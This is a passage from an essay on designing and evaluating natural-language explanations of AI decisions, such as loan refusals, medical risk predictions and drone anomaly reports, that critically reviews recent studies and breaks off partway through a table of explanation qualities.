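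Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a related conclusion by considering an ideal reader who knows how cases relate statistically to outcomes and makes perfect use of all available information. If an explanation is a function of the case and the prediction, it adds no information to them, so this reader gains nothing from it. Anyone who expects such an explanation to help is therefore assuming, reasonably, that real readers miss information they already have. For example, a loan officer may overlook a line on a long form but understand what it means once the explanation mentions it.

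In the drone example, an explanation can do little to help the operator judge whether the model is right. Most people can recognise a bus blocking a roundabout, so an operator who looks at the photograph and the model's answer already knows. An explanation might save time or direct attention to the correct part of the image, but those are different objectives, and the designer should state them.

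### How the reader's own knowledge helps

A reader with relevant knowledge can use an explanation to check whether the model used information that should matter (relevance) and whether it used that information in the right direction (mechanism). For example, a judge who sees that a model predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated has grounds to doubt the prediction.

This check is limited by the reader's knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe a dataset of hotel reviews in which the word "Chicago" was good evidence that a review was fake, although intuition would reject it. The hotels were all in Chicago, and people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who dismissed the prediction on seeing "Chicago" would have been wrong, though one who worked out the reason would have learned something about fake reviews.

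Their experiment tested whether such knowledge affects how people respond to a model. The researchers recruited 242 people online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles giving age and education, each with a prediction and a highlighted feature that had supposedly mattered most. The researchers chose every prediction and explanation themselves, without a real model. For 106 participants, they replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B".

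Participants who could not see the feature names agreed with the prediction 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the 136 who could. Chen and colleagues call this over-reliance without intuition, but the profiles had no true answers, so we can't tell which agreements were mistaken. Much of the gap also comes from the study's design. Half the predictions contradicted the common belief that education raises income. Participants who could see the names and held that belief accepted only about a quarter of those predictions, while participants who saw only labels such as "feature A" had no such reason to reject them.

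The better test kept the prediction the same and changed only the explanation. For example, the model predicts a high income for a 25-year-old with a master's degree, and the explanation highlights either education, which fits most people's expectations, or age, which doesn't. Among the 70 participants who held the expected beliefs, agreement was 90.71% when the explanation matched them and 83.57% when it violated them (*p* = 0.017). Each person judged two profiles of each kind, so the difference is 10 decisions out of 140.

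That is decent evidence that an explanation can change how people respond to a prediction by engaging their existing beliefs, but not that it makes them better at finding errors. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment does not directly validate their theorems.

### When a language model writes the explanation

A language-model explainer violates the theorems' main assumption because it has information that the system being explained lacks. The following is an inference from the theorems, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Nejadgholi and colleagues have tested it.

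Consider three sentences that might appear in a refusal letter:

- "Your debt ratio lowered your score." This comes from a feature attribution and describes *g*.
- "People with high debt ratios miss payments more often." This comes from the explainer's training and describes *f*.
- "The model refused you because people with high debt ratios miss payments more often." This presents the explainer's general knowledge as the model's reason.

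The sentence about missed payments could help even a reader who knows nothing about lending. The second theorem shows that explanations that come from *g* alone cannot do this. But the sentence would be just as true if the model had refused the applicant because of a postcode, so text like this may inform the reader about the task without describing the model. Nejadgholi and colleagues count new information from a language model's pre-trained knowledge among the desirable qualities of an explanation. Such information is useful for understanding the task, but it can mislead a reader who wants to understand the model.

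The added knowledge may not help detect errors either. An explainer that is given the refusal and has to justify it will tend to select facts that support it. If the bank wants its staff to catch mistakes, it could have a language model assess the application without access to the decision, then flag any disagreement between the two. The bank should label the model's assessment as a second opinion rather than an explanation.

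Self-explanations break a different assumption. The general knowledge is already part of *g*, but the model's first answer may not be the best it could give. A language model can answer wrongly and then, when asked to explain, state the fact that shows the mistake without correcting the answer. The explanation then contains information about the error that a reader might notice.

The result of Guo and colleagues still holds, because their ideal reader already knows everything general that the explainer could add. Such a reader would gain only from new information about the particular case, such as a document that the explainer had retrieved and the reader hadn't seen. Ordinary readers know much less, so correct general knowledge can help them.

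### What the three objectives leave out

The drone example does not fit the list, because the field agent's and the auditor's questions are not only about the model, the task or the model's errors. The field agent asks how to respond, and the auditor asks whether the decision followed policy.

*Recourse* means finding a change that would lead to a better outcome. For a refused applicant, this means finding another application *x*′ that the model would approve and the applicant could realistically achieve. Knowing why the model refused the original application doesn't give the applicant one. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, describe a hospital project that had this problem. The system predicted which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospital stays, and an algorithm listed the changes that would lower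 the predicted risk most. The list included past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. One participant said that suggestions had to be plausible, and that there was no sense in "calling everyone born in July".

The team stopped the algorithm from suggesting changes to features that can't be changed. Healthcare experts helped them link the remaining features to practical steps, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine. This made the advice usable, but following it may lower the predicted risk without lowering the real risk, as closing unused credit accounts may.

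*Contesting a decision* can involve an error that *z* does not capture. If the bank's file still lists a repaid debt, the model may give the right answer for that file, so *z*(*x*) = 0, but the decision is wrong for the applicant. The applicant can find this mistake only if the explanation shows which facts the bank used. The applicant also needs to know who receives challenges and how to reach them, and information about *f*, *g* or *z* does not include that.

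*Proof of compliance* needs a rule to compare the decision with. A model could correctly predict that someone won't repay a loan and still break the law by using a prohibited characteristic. Chen and colleagues say that auditors want to know whether a model and its errors conform to the law, but the law is not one of their three functions.

The broader list of objectives from Suresh and colleagues includes several that the 2025 list lacks. Debugging a model fits under the 2025 list's category of detecting errors, and learning about a subject fits under understanding the task. In one of their examples, a user wanted a model that predicted surgeons' performance mainly to find out what makes surgeons good. The 2025 list doesn't cover compliance, justifying an action to others, learning how one's data is used, or contesting a decision. Adding recourse, contesting and compliance would fill its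 most important gaps and keep it manageable.

### Starting from the reader's question

Designers can also classify explanations by the question they answer. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a question bank with nine main categories. They drafted questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what users of their products asked. The loan questions in the table are illustrations, and the last column gives the closest of the three objectives.

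| Category | Example for a loan model | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did you train it on? | Detecting errors |
| Output | What does this score mean, and how should I use it? | None |
| Performance | How often is it wrong about people like this? | Detecting errors |
| How | How does it score applications in general? | Understanding the model |
| Why | Why did it refuse this application? | Understanding the model |
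| Why not | Why didn't it approve this one? | Understanding the model |
| What if | What if the loan were smaller? | Understanding the model |
| How to be that | What would have to change for an approval? | None (recourse) |
| How to still be this | How much could my income fall before it refused me? | Understanding the model |

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. Many of the others were specific to one product, and the rest led to extra questions about topics such as how a system changes over time and what its terms mean. The practitioners often ranked "why" questions at the top and, to the researchers' surprise, repeatedly put performance at the bottom. They reported only three user questions about what would change an outcome. The products mostly supported analysts and other professionals, so this is probably weak evidence about refused applicants,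 for whom that question may matter most.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they heard about users' questions from designers, all at one company. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tested the bank with users. They watched 12 art historians think aloud while using an image-search tool for about 25 minutes each. The researchers found 11 needs that the bank didn't cover, including knowing what a given button does, which museum a picture comes from, and who is responsible for the system. They also struggled to tell some of the original questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is.

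Designers can collect people's questions more easily than their objectives, because people ask questions without prompting. But a question doesn't show what the person wants the answer for. In the hospital project, nine doctors and research nurses asked 54 questions, and all nine asked some form of "why". Their reasons included learning something new about the patient, choosing the next step, deciding whether the patient needed more time, and judging whether to believe the prediction. To find the objective, Liao and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people why they are asking and what a good answer would look like.

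### The UK regulator's six types

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, classifies explanations by the information they contain. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types:

- *Rationale*: the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- *Responsibility*: who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- *Data*: what data went into the decision, and what data trained the model.
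- *Fairness*: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- *Safety and performance*: how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is.
- *Impact*: what the system and its decisions may mean for the person and for society.

Each type can have an outcome-based part, about one decision, and a process-based part, about how the organisation designed and runs the system. This distinction helps decide what a language model should write. The process-based part is largely the same for every applicant, so staff can write and check it once. An explainer given only one application has no information about how the bank tested for bias, so it may invent a fairness explanation if the prompt asks for one.

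The ICO's list covers people affected by decisions better than the three objectives do. It gives purposes for each of its six types of explanation, and for five of them these include challenging a decision. A rationale explanation should also help people change their behaviour to get a better result, and a responsibility explanation gives people the contact they need to appeal. The types can be combined, so a letter to an applicant might need the rationale, data and responsibility explanations but little about security.

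"Reassurance", which the ICO gives as a purpose for three types of explanation, is a poor objective for a designer because a well-written letter can reassure an applicant whether or not the decision was sound. A better objective would be to make applicants more confident in sound decisions and less confident in unsound ones.

*Part 2* of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's guidance describes the guidance as good practice rather than a statutory code, so covering all six explanation types does not prove that an organisation has met its legal duties. UK organisations should also check the guidance against the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are now in force.

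The three systems work best in sequence. A designer starts with the reader's question and uses the follow-up questions to turn it into an objective, which is the only basis for deciding what to test. The ICO's types then help the designer check that the answer includes the necessary information.

### Writing an objective that can fail

The goal "help doctors understand the prediction" is too vague to test, because almost any readable text would seem to meet it. Guo and colleagues define an explanation's value by how much it improves a specified decision, so the designer must state the possible actions, the possible facts and a score for each combination. The template below adapts this approach, using their example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy.

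1. *Reader and action.* A doctor will either order a biopsy or not.
2. *Information already available.* The doctor has a chest X-ray, other information about the patient and the model's risk score.
3. *Objective.* The explanation should help the doctor notice when the risk score is wrong.
4. *True answer.* The disease is either present or absent. Only patients who have a biopsy get a result, so the test should use past cases in which the answer is known. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.
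5. *Score.* A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. The scoring must penalise both kinds of mistake, because an explanation that made doctors reject every prediction would catch every error.
6. *Comparison.* Other doctors judge the same cases with the risk score but no explanation.
7. *Margin.* The designer decides before the test how large an improvement would justify using the explanation.

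The finished objective might be: "On past cases with known results, doctors who see the explanation will score at least 0.03 more per patient than doctors who see only the risk score." If the doctors fell short of that margin, the designer would know that the explanation had not met the objective.

The designer should check how much improvement is possible before choosing the margin. Guo and colleagues estimated from hospital records, using the scoring above, that perfect use of the patient information would raise the average score by about 0.12 over making the same choice for everyone. A target improvement of 0.2 would therefore have been impossible.

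How much an explanation helps also depends on how well readers do without it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Explanations made almost no difference when people judged whether product reviews were positive, which they do well unaided. Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by about 7 points, which is a good reason to include a dummy explanation in the comparison.

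The same template works for objectives outside the original three, but each has its own test of success. For recourse, applicants should be able to name a change they could actually make, and the model should approve the application when someone enters that change. For contesting a decision, the designer can plant a mistake in a sample file and see whether readers find it and know where to report it. For compliance, an investigator who reads the explanation should reach the same verdict as a colleague who has the complete records.

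## Turning audience and objective into a prompt and a format

After recording the reader and the objective, a designer still has to choose which model writes the explanation, what evidence that model receives, what type of text it produces, how the text appears on the page or screen, and whether the reader can ask questions afterwards. Nejadgholi and colleagues list options for each choice but give little advice on when to prefer one over another. Other researchers have built and tested systems using different options, and their results offer some guidance.

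### Choosing the explainer and its evidence

When the system being explained is itself a language model, a self-explanation is the easiest to produce, because it takes one request and no extra evidence. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) argue against it in *PONTE*, and would use a language model only to translate evidence that another method has already produced, such as a feature attribution or a counterfactual. They cite experiments in which language models had to find the smallest change to an input that would alter their own decision. The models often changed the input too much or failed to alter the decision.

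A separate explainer still depends on the quality of its evidence. Vineis and colleagues assume that the underlying model is accurate and the attribution method is reliable. If the attribution is poor, a fluent text based on it will be wrong, and comparing the text with the attribution won't reveal the error.

The reader's question largely determines which evidence to collect. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matched categories from the question bank of Liao and colleagues to explanation methods in a loan experiment. It used SHAP for "why" questions and, for "how to be that", a method that searches for the smallest change to an applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction. For "what if", people could enter new values and see the new prediction. For "how", they saw a plot of one feature's effect on predictions in general.

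*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) shows that a basic explainer needs little input. The system gives GPT-4o a list of the most important features, each with its value and SHAP contribution, and a line stating what the model predicts. For one house, the first feature is a living area of 2,090 square feet, with a contribution of 16,382.07. A suitable explanation would be that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. The line stating that the model predicts house prices matters because nothing else shows that the contribution is in dollars. Writing and grading all 2,197 explanations in the experiment cost about $8.44.

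This evidence can't support some sentences. One style that Zytek and colleagues tested used phrases such as "the larger file size", but the list gave only the file's own size, not what size is normal, so the explainer had no basis for the comparison. The system's automated grader gave these texts an accuracy score of zero, probably because it couldn't verify the comparison. A designer who wants words like "high" or "unusual" in the text should include typical values in the evidence.

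The evidence should also use concepts that the reader knows. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Reiter (2019) describes showing an ecology professor some explanations from a system that classified leaves. The professor struggled with several because they relied on features he didn't normally use to tell leaves apart. Simpler wording would not have solved this. The engineer who built the system would probably have had no trouble with the same explanations.

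Some designers also give the explainer reference documents. PONTE can retrieve passages from a chosen set of medical papers or financial documents, so that general claims in the explanation come from an approved source. This makes information about the task more reliable, but it doesn't show why the model produced its output.

### Output type and presentation form

The output type should depend on what the reader will do next. Different types need different evidence and fail in different ways.

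| Output type | Suits a reader who | Evidence it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | Must act quickly | A ranking of the factors, to show what to leave out | The reader follows wrong advice more readily |
| Contrast | Expected a different output | A description of the normal or expected case | The explainer invents the normal case |
| Counterfactual | Wants a different outcome next time | A change that someone has tested on the model | The reader cannot make the change |
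| Structured narrative | Compares or checks many cases | Something to put under every heading | The explainer fills a heading without evidence |

Nejadgholi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Swaroop and colleagues on the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Simpler explanations led to faster decisions but increased the risk of over-reliance, while more detailed ones improved understanding but slowed people down. A short explanation is therefore a reasonable choice for a field agent, but a poor default for a reader who has time to check the advice.

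Presentation formats include plain text, highlighted parts of an image, charts, and sliders that let the reader try other values. *CHiRPE* (2026) asked five clinicians how well seven formats matched the way they would understand information about symptoms. On a seven-point scale, plots of each word's contribution averaged 2.0, bar charts of symptoms 4.2, a single narrative 5.8, and a graph with a narrative 6.0. Five clinicians are too few to show whether adding the graph helps, but the gap between word plots and narratives is large. The ratings measure how natural the formats seemed, so the clinicians might still have made equally good decisions with any of them.

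Zytek and colleagues suggest grading each text explanation automatically before anyone sees it, and showing the original chart instead if the grade is too low. This makes sense for readers who can interpret the chart. A refused loan applicant probably can't, so a bank would need to fall back on a plain template or a member of staff.

### The drone prompt, field by field

Nejadgholi and colleagues demonstrate their classification on a photograph from a drone that monitors traffic. Their system prompt has six fields, each named after a row of the classification.

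| Field | What the prompt specifies |
|---|---|
| Task type | Detect and explain departures from the expected pattern in the image |
| Data type | Images from a camera on an aerial vehicle, with red boxes around moving objects |
| Audience | A technical operator who manages the vehicle |
| Objective | Evidence for why the behaviour is an anomaly, so that the operator understands its nature |
| Output type | A yes-or-no decision, a contrast between expected and observed behaviour, and a confidence level |
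| Presentation form | Four headings: "Anomaly Detected", "Expected Normal", "Observed Anomaly" and "Confidence Level" |

GPT-4o answered "Yes" under the first heading. Under the second, it wrote that vehicles should travel counter-clockwise around the central island and enter and leave at set points. Under the third, it reported a bus across the roundabout, blocking the lanes and possibly causing a traffic jam. It gave its confidence as "High".

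The separate heading for expected behaviour is the best part of this format. Where people drive on the left, traffic goes clockwise around a roundabout, so an operator there would immediately see that the model had started from a wrong assumption. The fixed wording of the confidence level is also useful. The only alternative to "High" is a phrase recommending a manual check, so software could send those cases to a person.

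The prompt also has weaknesses. It tells the model to provide evidence for why the behaviour is an anomaly, but gives no instructions for filling in "Observed Anomaly" when the photograph is normal. This could encourage the model to report an anomaly that isn't there. The answer about the bus also doesn't mention the red boxes, which are the only information about movement in a still photograph. The claim that the bus was blocking traffic depends heavily on whether it had stopped or was driving through.

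The example is one answer to one photograph. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest assessing the correctness, confidence and actionability of such answers in real use, but report no evaluation. The confidence level is the model's own rating, and there is no evidence of how often answers rated "High" are correct. A designer could measure this by running the prompt on a few hundred labelled photographs and counting the errors at each level. GPT-4o both made the decision and explained it, so the explanation gives the operator no independent check on whether the model interpreted the scene correctly.

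For other readers, the paper changes the question and the form of the answer.

| Reader | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Why does this behaviour deviate from normal patterns? | Decision, contrast and confidence level |
| Developer | Why or how does the model detect this as an anomaly? | Highlighted parts of the image, or features that would have changed the decision |
| Field agent | What is the situation, and how should I respond? | Short summary, implications and next steps |
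| Auditor | Does the decision follow policy, and was the process valid? | Traceable reasoning, decision criteria and a record of the inputs |

Nejadgholi and colleagues wrote a full prompt only for the operator. Prompts for the developer, field agent and auditor would need more than a new audience line, because only the operator's question can be answered from the photograph. To answer the developer, someone would have to test the model, for example by running it again on a copy of the photograph without the bus. The field agent's answer depends on where the roundabout is, who is nearby and what the procedures allow. The auditor's answer depends on the policy and a log of what the system did. An explainer given only the auditor's question and the photograph can still write a confident paragraph about compliance without having the policy.

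### Naming the reader and showing examples

In *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations*, Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) tested how a prompt should describe the reader. They took 100 statements about everyday matters, such as the value of educational technology, and wrote a separate explanation of each for three audiences, such as students, teachers and parents. They then scored language models' explanations by their similarity to the human-written ones, with a maximum score of 1.

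Prompts that named both the audience and its interest averaged a similarity of 0.634, compared with 0.599 for the audience alone and 0.602 for the interest alone. Opening the prompt with "You are a helpful assistant" lowered similarity from 0.635 to 0.590. Letting a model write its own prompt also worked less well than the fixed template, partly because the model added requirements nobody had asked for.

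These results weakly support keeping audience and objective as separate fields. The gain from naming both is about 0.03, the topics were not AI decisions, and the models are now old. Similarity to one reference text is also a crude measure. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 because it wrote long lists, which some readers might have preferred.

A designer can also show the explainer a few finished explanations to imitate. Zytek and colleagues tested this with their SHAP texts, and GPT-4o graded the results. The scores below are out of 4.

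| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Match to the desired style | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One handwritten | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Five handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One handwritten, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Without examples, the texts were accurate and complete but long and stiff. One handwritten example fixed most of the style problem but made the texts somewhat less accurate. The best overall mix added three examples that the system had generated and the grader had passed as accurate and complete. This mix had an advantage because the same grader scored the final texts. The grader also caused some of the apparent loss in accuracy by mistakenly giving zero to a mushroom text that had repeated its evidence correctly.

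An explainer may copy errors from the examples in its prompt along with their style. One handwritten example, about a pupil's chance of passing a course, includes the claim that "male students tend to be more likely to fail". A SHAP value for one pupil cannot support that generalization. Someone should check each example against its evidence before adding it to the prompt.

### XstrAI: one set of evidence, three readers

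*Who Are You Explaining To?*, from August 2026, introduces XstrAI, a system that explains medical predictions to clinicians, patients and data scientists. It does in four steps what a single prompt would normally do.

1. *Evidence card.* A fixed record holds the prediction, the value and SHAP contribution of each factor, what the factors mean, and limits on what the text may claim. All three readers' texts start from the same evidence, and no later step can alter it.
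2. *Planner.* A language model decides how to present the evidence to this reader, including the order of the factors, the tone and any cautions.
3. *Writer.* A language model receives both the card and the plan, and writes the explanation.
4. *Reviewer.* A different language model checks that the text uses only evidence from the card, keeps the direction and relative size of each factor's effect, describes the model's behaviour rather than a diagnosis or a cause, gives no treatment or lifestyle advice, and suits the reader. It accepts the text or sends it back to the planner, the writer or both, with instructions. The system allows at most two revisions.

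One recorded review shows why the last step is useful. A draft for a patient listed every factor under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, but two of them, hypertension and gender, had lowered the prediction. The reviewer scored the draft 2 out of 5 and told the writer to separate the factors that raised the prediction from those that lowered it.

The researchers tested XstrAI on 208 cases from two public datasets, one on diabetes and one on stroke. They compared it with several simpler systems, including a single prompt that describes the reader's role. They ran that prompt on two models, Qwen and Gemma, so the last column of the table gives two figures.

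| Measure | XstrAI | Role line in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Audience match, stroke | 0.89 | 0.42 and 0.44 |
| Audience match, diabetes | 0.83 | 0.35 and 0.41 |
| School grade needed to read the patient texts | 12.1 | 12.8 and 10.4 |
| Agreement with SHAP on direction, patient texts | 0.698 | 0.992 and 0.991 |

To measure audience match, the researchers collected sentences from medical papers for clinicians, engineering papers for data scientists, and the public health website MedlinePlus for patients. They checked which collection each explanation resembled most. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The role line did worst on explanations written for patients, which matched in only 1% to 27% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. XstrAI's explanations for patients matched in 79% of stroke cases and 99% of diabetes cases.

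That is a big improvement in how the texts sound, but a text can resemble a health website and still be hard to read. The patient texts still needed a twelfth-grade reading level, the last year of American high school. Gemma with a role line produced texts at a tenth-grade level. A simple formula gives the reading grade, so a designer could set a maximum and have a program reject any text above it. This would be more reliable than asking a language model to judge whether the text suits a patient.

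The comparison also doesn't show which part of XstrAI produced the gain. The researchers credit the reviewer, but XstrAI also has a planner and much more detailed instructions than the role line. A single long prompt containing those instructions might have achieved much of the same effect. When three language models ranked the texts from 14 systems, XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians but third for data scientists, behind both versions of the role line. Data scientists want all the numbers, and a single dense prompt provides them.

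The direction scores are more worrying. An explanation agrees with SHAP on direction when it correctly describes a factor as raising or lowering the prediction. XstrAI's texts for clinicians and data scientists scored 1.0, but its patient texts scored 0.698. The score doesn't distinguish factors whose direction was reversed from those whose direction was left vague. The role line scored 0.99 for the same readers, so writing for patients isn't the cause. The reviewer didn't prevent the failures, although checking direction was one of its five tasks. The paper's claim of strong alignment with the evidence is fair for the clinician and data scientist texts, but not for the patient texts.

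XstrAI also deliberately left every measured value out of the patient texts. This makes them less intimidating, but a patient who reads only that "blood pressure" influenced the result cannot tell if the clinic entered the wrong reading. The underlying diabetes model was right in only 68% of test cases, so patients have good reason to look for mistakes.

Finally, 15 people, five from each audience, rated some of the texts. People with no medical or technical background stood in for patients. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave 4.7 for understanding and 4.1 for trust, while the lay readers gave 4.2 and 3.0. The raters saw only XstrAI's texts, so their scores don't show that XstrAI beats a role line. They also rated their own understanding, and a reader can sincerely agree with "I understood the factors influencing the model prediction" while believing that one factor had the opposite of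 its actual effect.

### When reordering becomes distortion

XstrAI deliberately reorders the factors in its texts for patients. Factors that a patient can change, such as body mass index, moved up an average of 0.622 places from their SHAP ranking, while fixed ones such as age moved down 0.305. The order hardly changed in the texts for clinicians and data scientists.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* presents this as legitimate adaptation, and a good argument for it is that patients can do something about their weight but not their age. Reiter argues more broadly for giving up some accuracy to make explanations easier to follow. He describes a model that gives John a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years, based on his smoking, age, sex, race, education and family history. The most accurate explanation lists all of these factors. Reiter thinks people would understand a different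 version better: John may develop lung cancer because he has smoked a pack a day for half a century, although the disease doesn't run in his family. The model doesn't calculate the relations expressed by "because" and "although", but this version is much easier to remember.

But Reiter's version also leaves out the 6%, which John would probably want to know. "May develop lung cancer" could mean almost any risk. The order of factors can also mislead, because most people assume that the first one listed mattered most. If age contributed most to a diabetes prediction but the text begins with weight, the patient may think weight was the main reason and expect too much from losing weight.

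Whether a change is acceptable depends on the objective. An explanation meant to help the patient find a better outcome should put the changeable factors first. If it is meant to help the patient understand the model, the order is part of the content, and changing it without saying so misinforms the reader. One extra sentence can serve both purposes: "Your age affected this result most. Of the things you can change, your weight affected it most." Nejadgholi and colleagues similarly accept selective disclosure only if it leaves the facts accurate.

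Whatever its objective, an explanation must get the direction of each effect right. A patient who believes that a factor raised the prediction when the factor lowered it misunderstands the model and might try to change the wrong thing. XstrAI's rules also conflict slightly. The reviewer must reject lifestyle advice, but the planner promotes changeable factors because the patient could act on them. As a result, the patient gets a hint about what to change without the guidance a doctor would add.

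### Adjusting the text to one person

XstrAI writes for a type of reader. PONTE starts with a type, such as patient or loan applicant, and then adjusts to the individual. It stores the reader's preferences as four numbers between 0 and 1, for how technical, how long, how deep and how actionable the text should be. When the reader comments on a draft, a language model turns the comment into a change Δ between −1 and 1 for each number, and the system updates the preferences *s*:

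*s*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*s*ₜ + 0.2 Δₜ),

where "clip" keeps every value between 0 and 1. Suppose an applicant's setting for technical language is 0.5 and the applicant complains about jargon. If the model turns the complaint into −1, the setting falls to 0.3, and the system writes a new draft.

Each draft must pass three checks. Ordinary software compares the numbers in the text with those in the evidence and confirms that the text mentions every feature the counterfactual changes. A language model then checks whether the style is close enough to the reader's settings. If a draft fails, the system rewrites it with feedback, up to ten times.

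Vineis and colleagues tested PONTE on predictions of diabetes and loan default, comparing it with a single draft written from the same prompt and evidence. The numbers were already right in 96% to 99% of single drafts, and PONTE raised this to 100%. The checks for completeness and style made more difference. With one model, the share of diabetes texts that mentioned every necessary feature rose from 80% to 99%. With another, the share in the right style rose from 39% to 94%. Successful runs needed fewer than two steps on average.

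PONTE rewrites a text until it passes the same checks that produce these pass rates, so the rates show that the loop works but not that the explanations are good. The number check is still worth copying because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. However, it misses false statements that contain no numbers, such as "your debts caused the model to doubt your honesty". Vineis and colleagues left correctness out of their human evaluation, saying that the software guarantees it, but the software guarantees only that the figures are correct.

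Seventeen people, nine of them with a background in computer science, judged the style of PONTE's texts while playing a patient, clinician, loan applicant or bank officer. Their ratings agreed well with the intended level of technical language (0.857 out of 1), but less well with the intended actionability (0.732) and depth (0.688). A designer who wants an actionable text should therefore specify the content, such as "name two changes that the model would accept", instead of raising a general actionability setting.

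A reader's preferences are also a poor substitute for an objective. A patient who dislikes numbers may ask for fewer and lose the one figure that would have exposed a mistake. The reader should control length and vocabulary, while the designer decides which facts always stay in.

### Letting the reader ask questions

Because no designer can predict everything a reader will want to know, *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) proposes that a system create the explanation turn by turn, while tracking what the reader seems to understand. In the paper's example of a security weakness in a company's network, the legal department asks whether the weakness breaks data protection law, and the IT department asks what would happen if it blocked a certain connection. The proposal is untested, and the paper lists many unsolved problems, such as how to tell what a reader has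 misunderstood without interrupting to ask.

Some evidence supports simpler forms of dialogue. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) tested people who were not AI experts before and after a conversation about a fixed explanation, and reported that its system improved their understanding, acceptance and trust. More acceptance and trust are good results only if the AI system is right, so experiments on decisions are more informative.

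He and colleagues ran a study with 306 people, who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, and could change their answer after seeing the AI system's advice and explanations. Those with a chat interface understood the system slightly better and trusted it more than those with a dashboard, a screen of charts and controls. But both groups followed wrong advice too often, and letting people talk freely with a language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand a system better than they do. A fluent conversation could easily strengthen that feeling.

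A smaller experiment, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), found no performance benefit from conversational explanations. In it, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model. Everyone saw charts of how the model worked. Some could also question a language model, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers.

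| Measure | Chat | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups predicted better than the flawed model, whose average error was 120.6, but the experiment had no unassisted group, so it can't show whether either kind of help contributed. Participants also made little use of the assistance, and 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, a good list of answers costs much less than a chatbot, and staff can check every answer in advance.

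Chat does seem to make information easier to get. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard in industrial decision tasks that did not involve explaining a model. People found the chatbot less mentally demanding, but this advantage disappeared as the tasks became more complex, and neither interface was consistently more accurate.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) found a similar pattern when people with healthcare backgrounds used a chat and a dashboard to examine the same heart disease model. Only five of the ten participants gave usable responses. They rated the chat clearer and easier to use, but trusted the two equally. When asked which factor contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five named the most important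 factor for patients in general instead, because it showed the charts for that patient and for all patients side by side. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the chat and the dashboard.

Barbu and colleagues designed their chat so that the language model never receives the results. It interprets the question and chooses a function to run, and the software then displays the output in a fixed template. The model therefore can't misreport a number, and no patient's record goes to an outside company. The answers are more rigid as a result, and one interviewee complained of getting a ranked table after asking for the single most important factor.

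Two problems from this project apply to any explanation by chat. One participant thought that the language model running the chat had made the heart disease predictions, so the interface should name the system being explained and keep it distinct from the assistant. When a question didn't specify a patient, some of the language models the researchers tried picked one without telling the user. An assistant should ask which case the user means.

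In *RIXA*, Becker, Schwall and colleagues propose that the assistant should inform readers without drawing conclusions for them, and tell them when something is unknown. This might reduce over-reliance, but they had not yet tested it with users. The rule is better suited to a loan officer who has to form an independent judgement than to an applicant who needs to know what to do next.

Dialogue also makes more work for examiners, because two applicants refused for the same reason may ask different questions and get different accounts of the decision. A bank that offers a chat should first give everyone the essential reasons in writing, since many people will never ask. It should also keep a record of each conversation.

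## Choosing the qualities the explanation must have

The same prompt and evidence can produce dozens of different texts, so a designer needs a way to decide which are good enough to send. Nejadgholi and colleagues list fifteen qualities that an explanation might have. Some of these qualities conflict, so the designer has to choose among them.

### The fifteen qualities

The list groups qualities by whether they concern what the explanation claims (content), how it is set out (presentation), or its value to the reader (user-centred). The examples below come from an imaginary letter to someone who was refused a loan.

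| Group | Quality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Accurately reflects the system's reasoning | Lacks it: "Your short credit history decided this", when the postcode did |
| | Completeness | Covers all the relevant factors | Lacks it: names the debt ratio but not an equally important missed payment |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Lacks it: one copy of the letter blames debt and another blames income |
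| | Continuity | A small change in the input changes the explanation only slightly | Lacks it: one more euro of salary replaces every reason |
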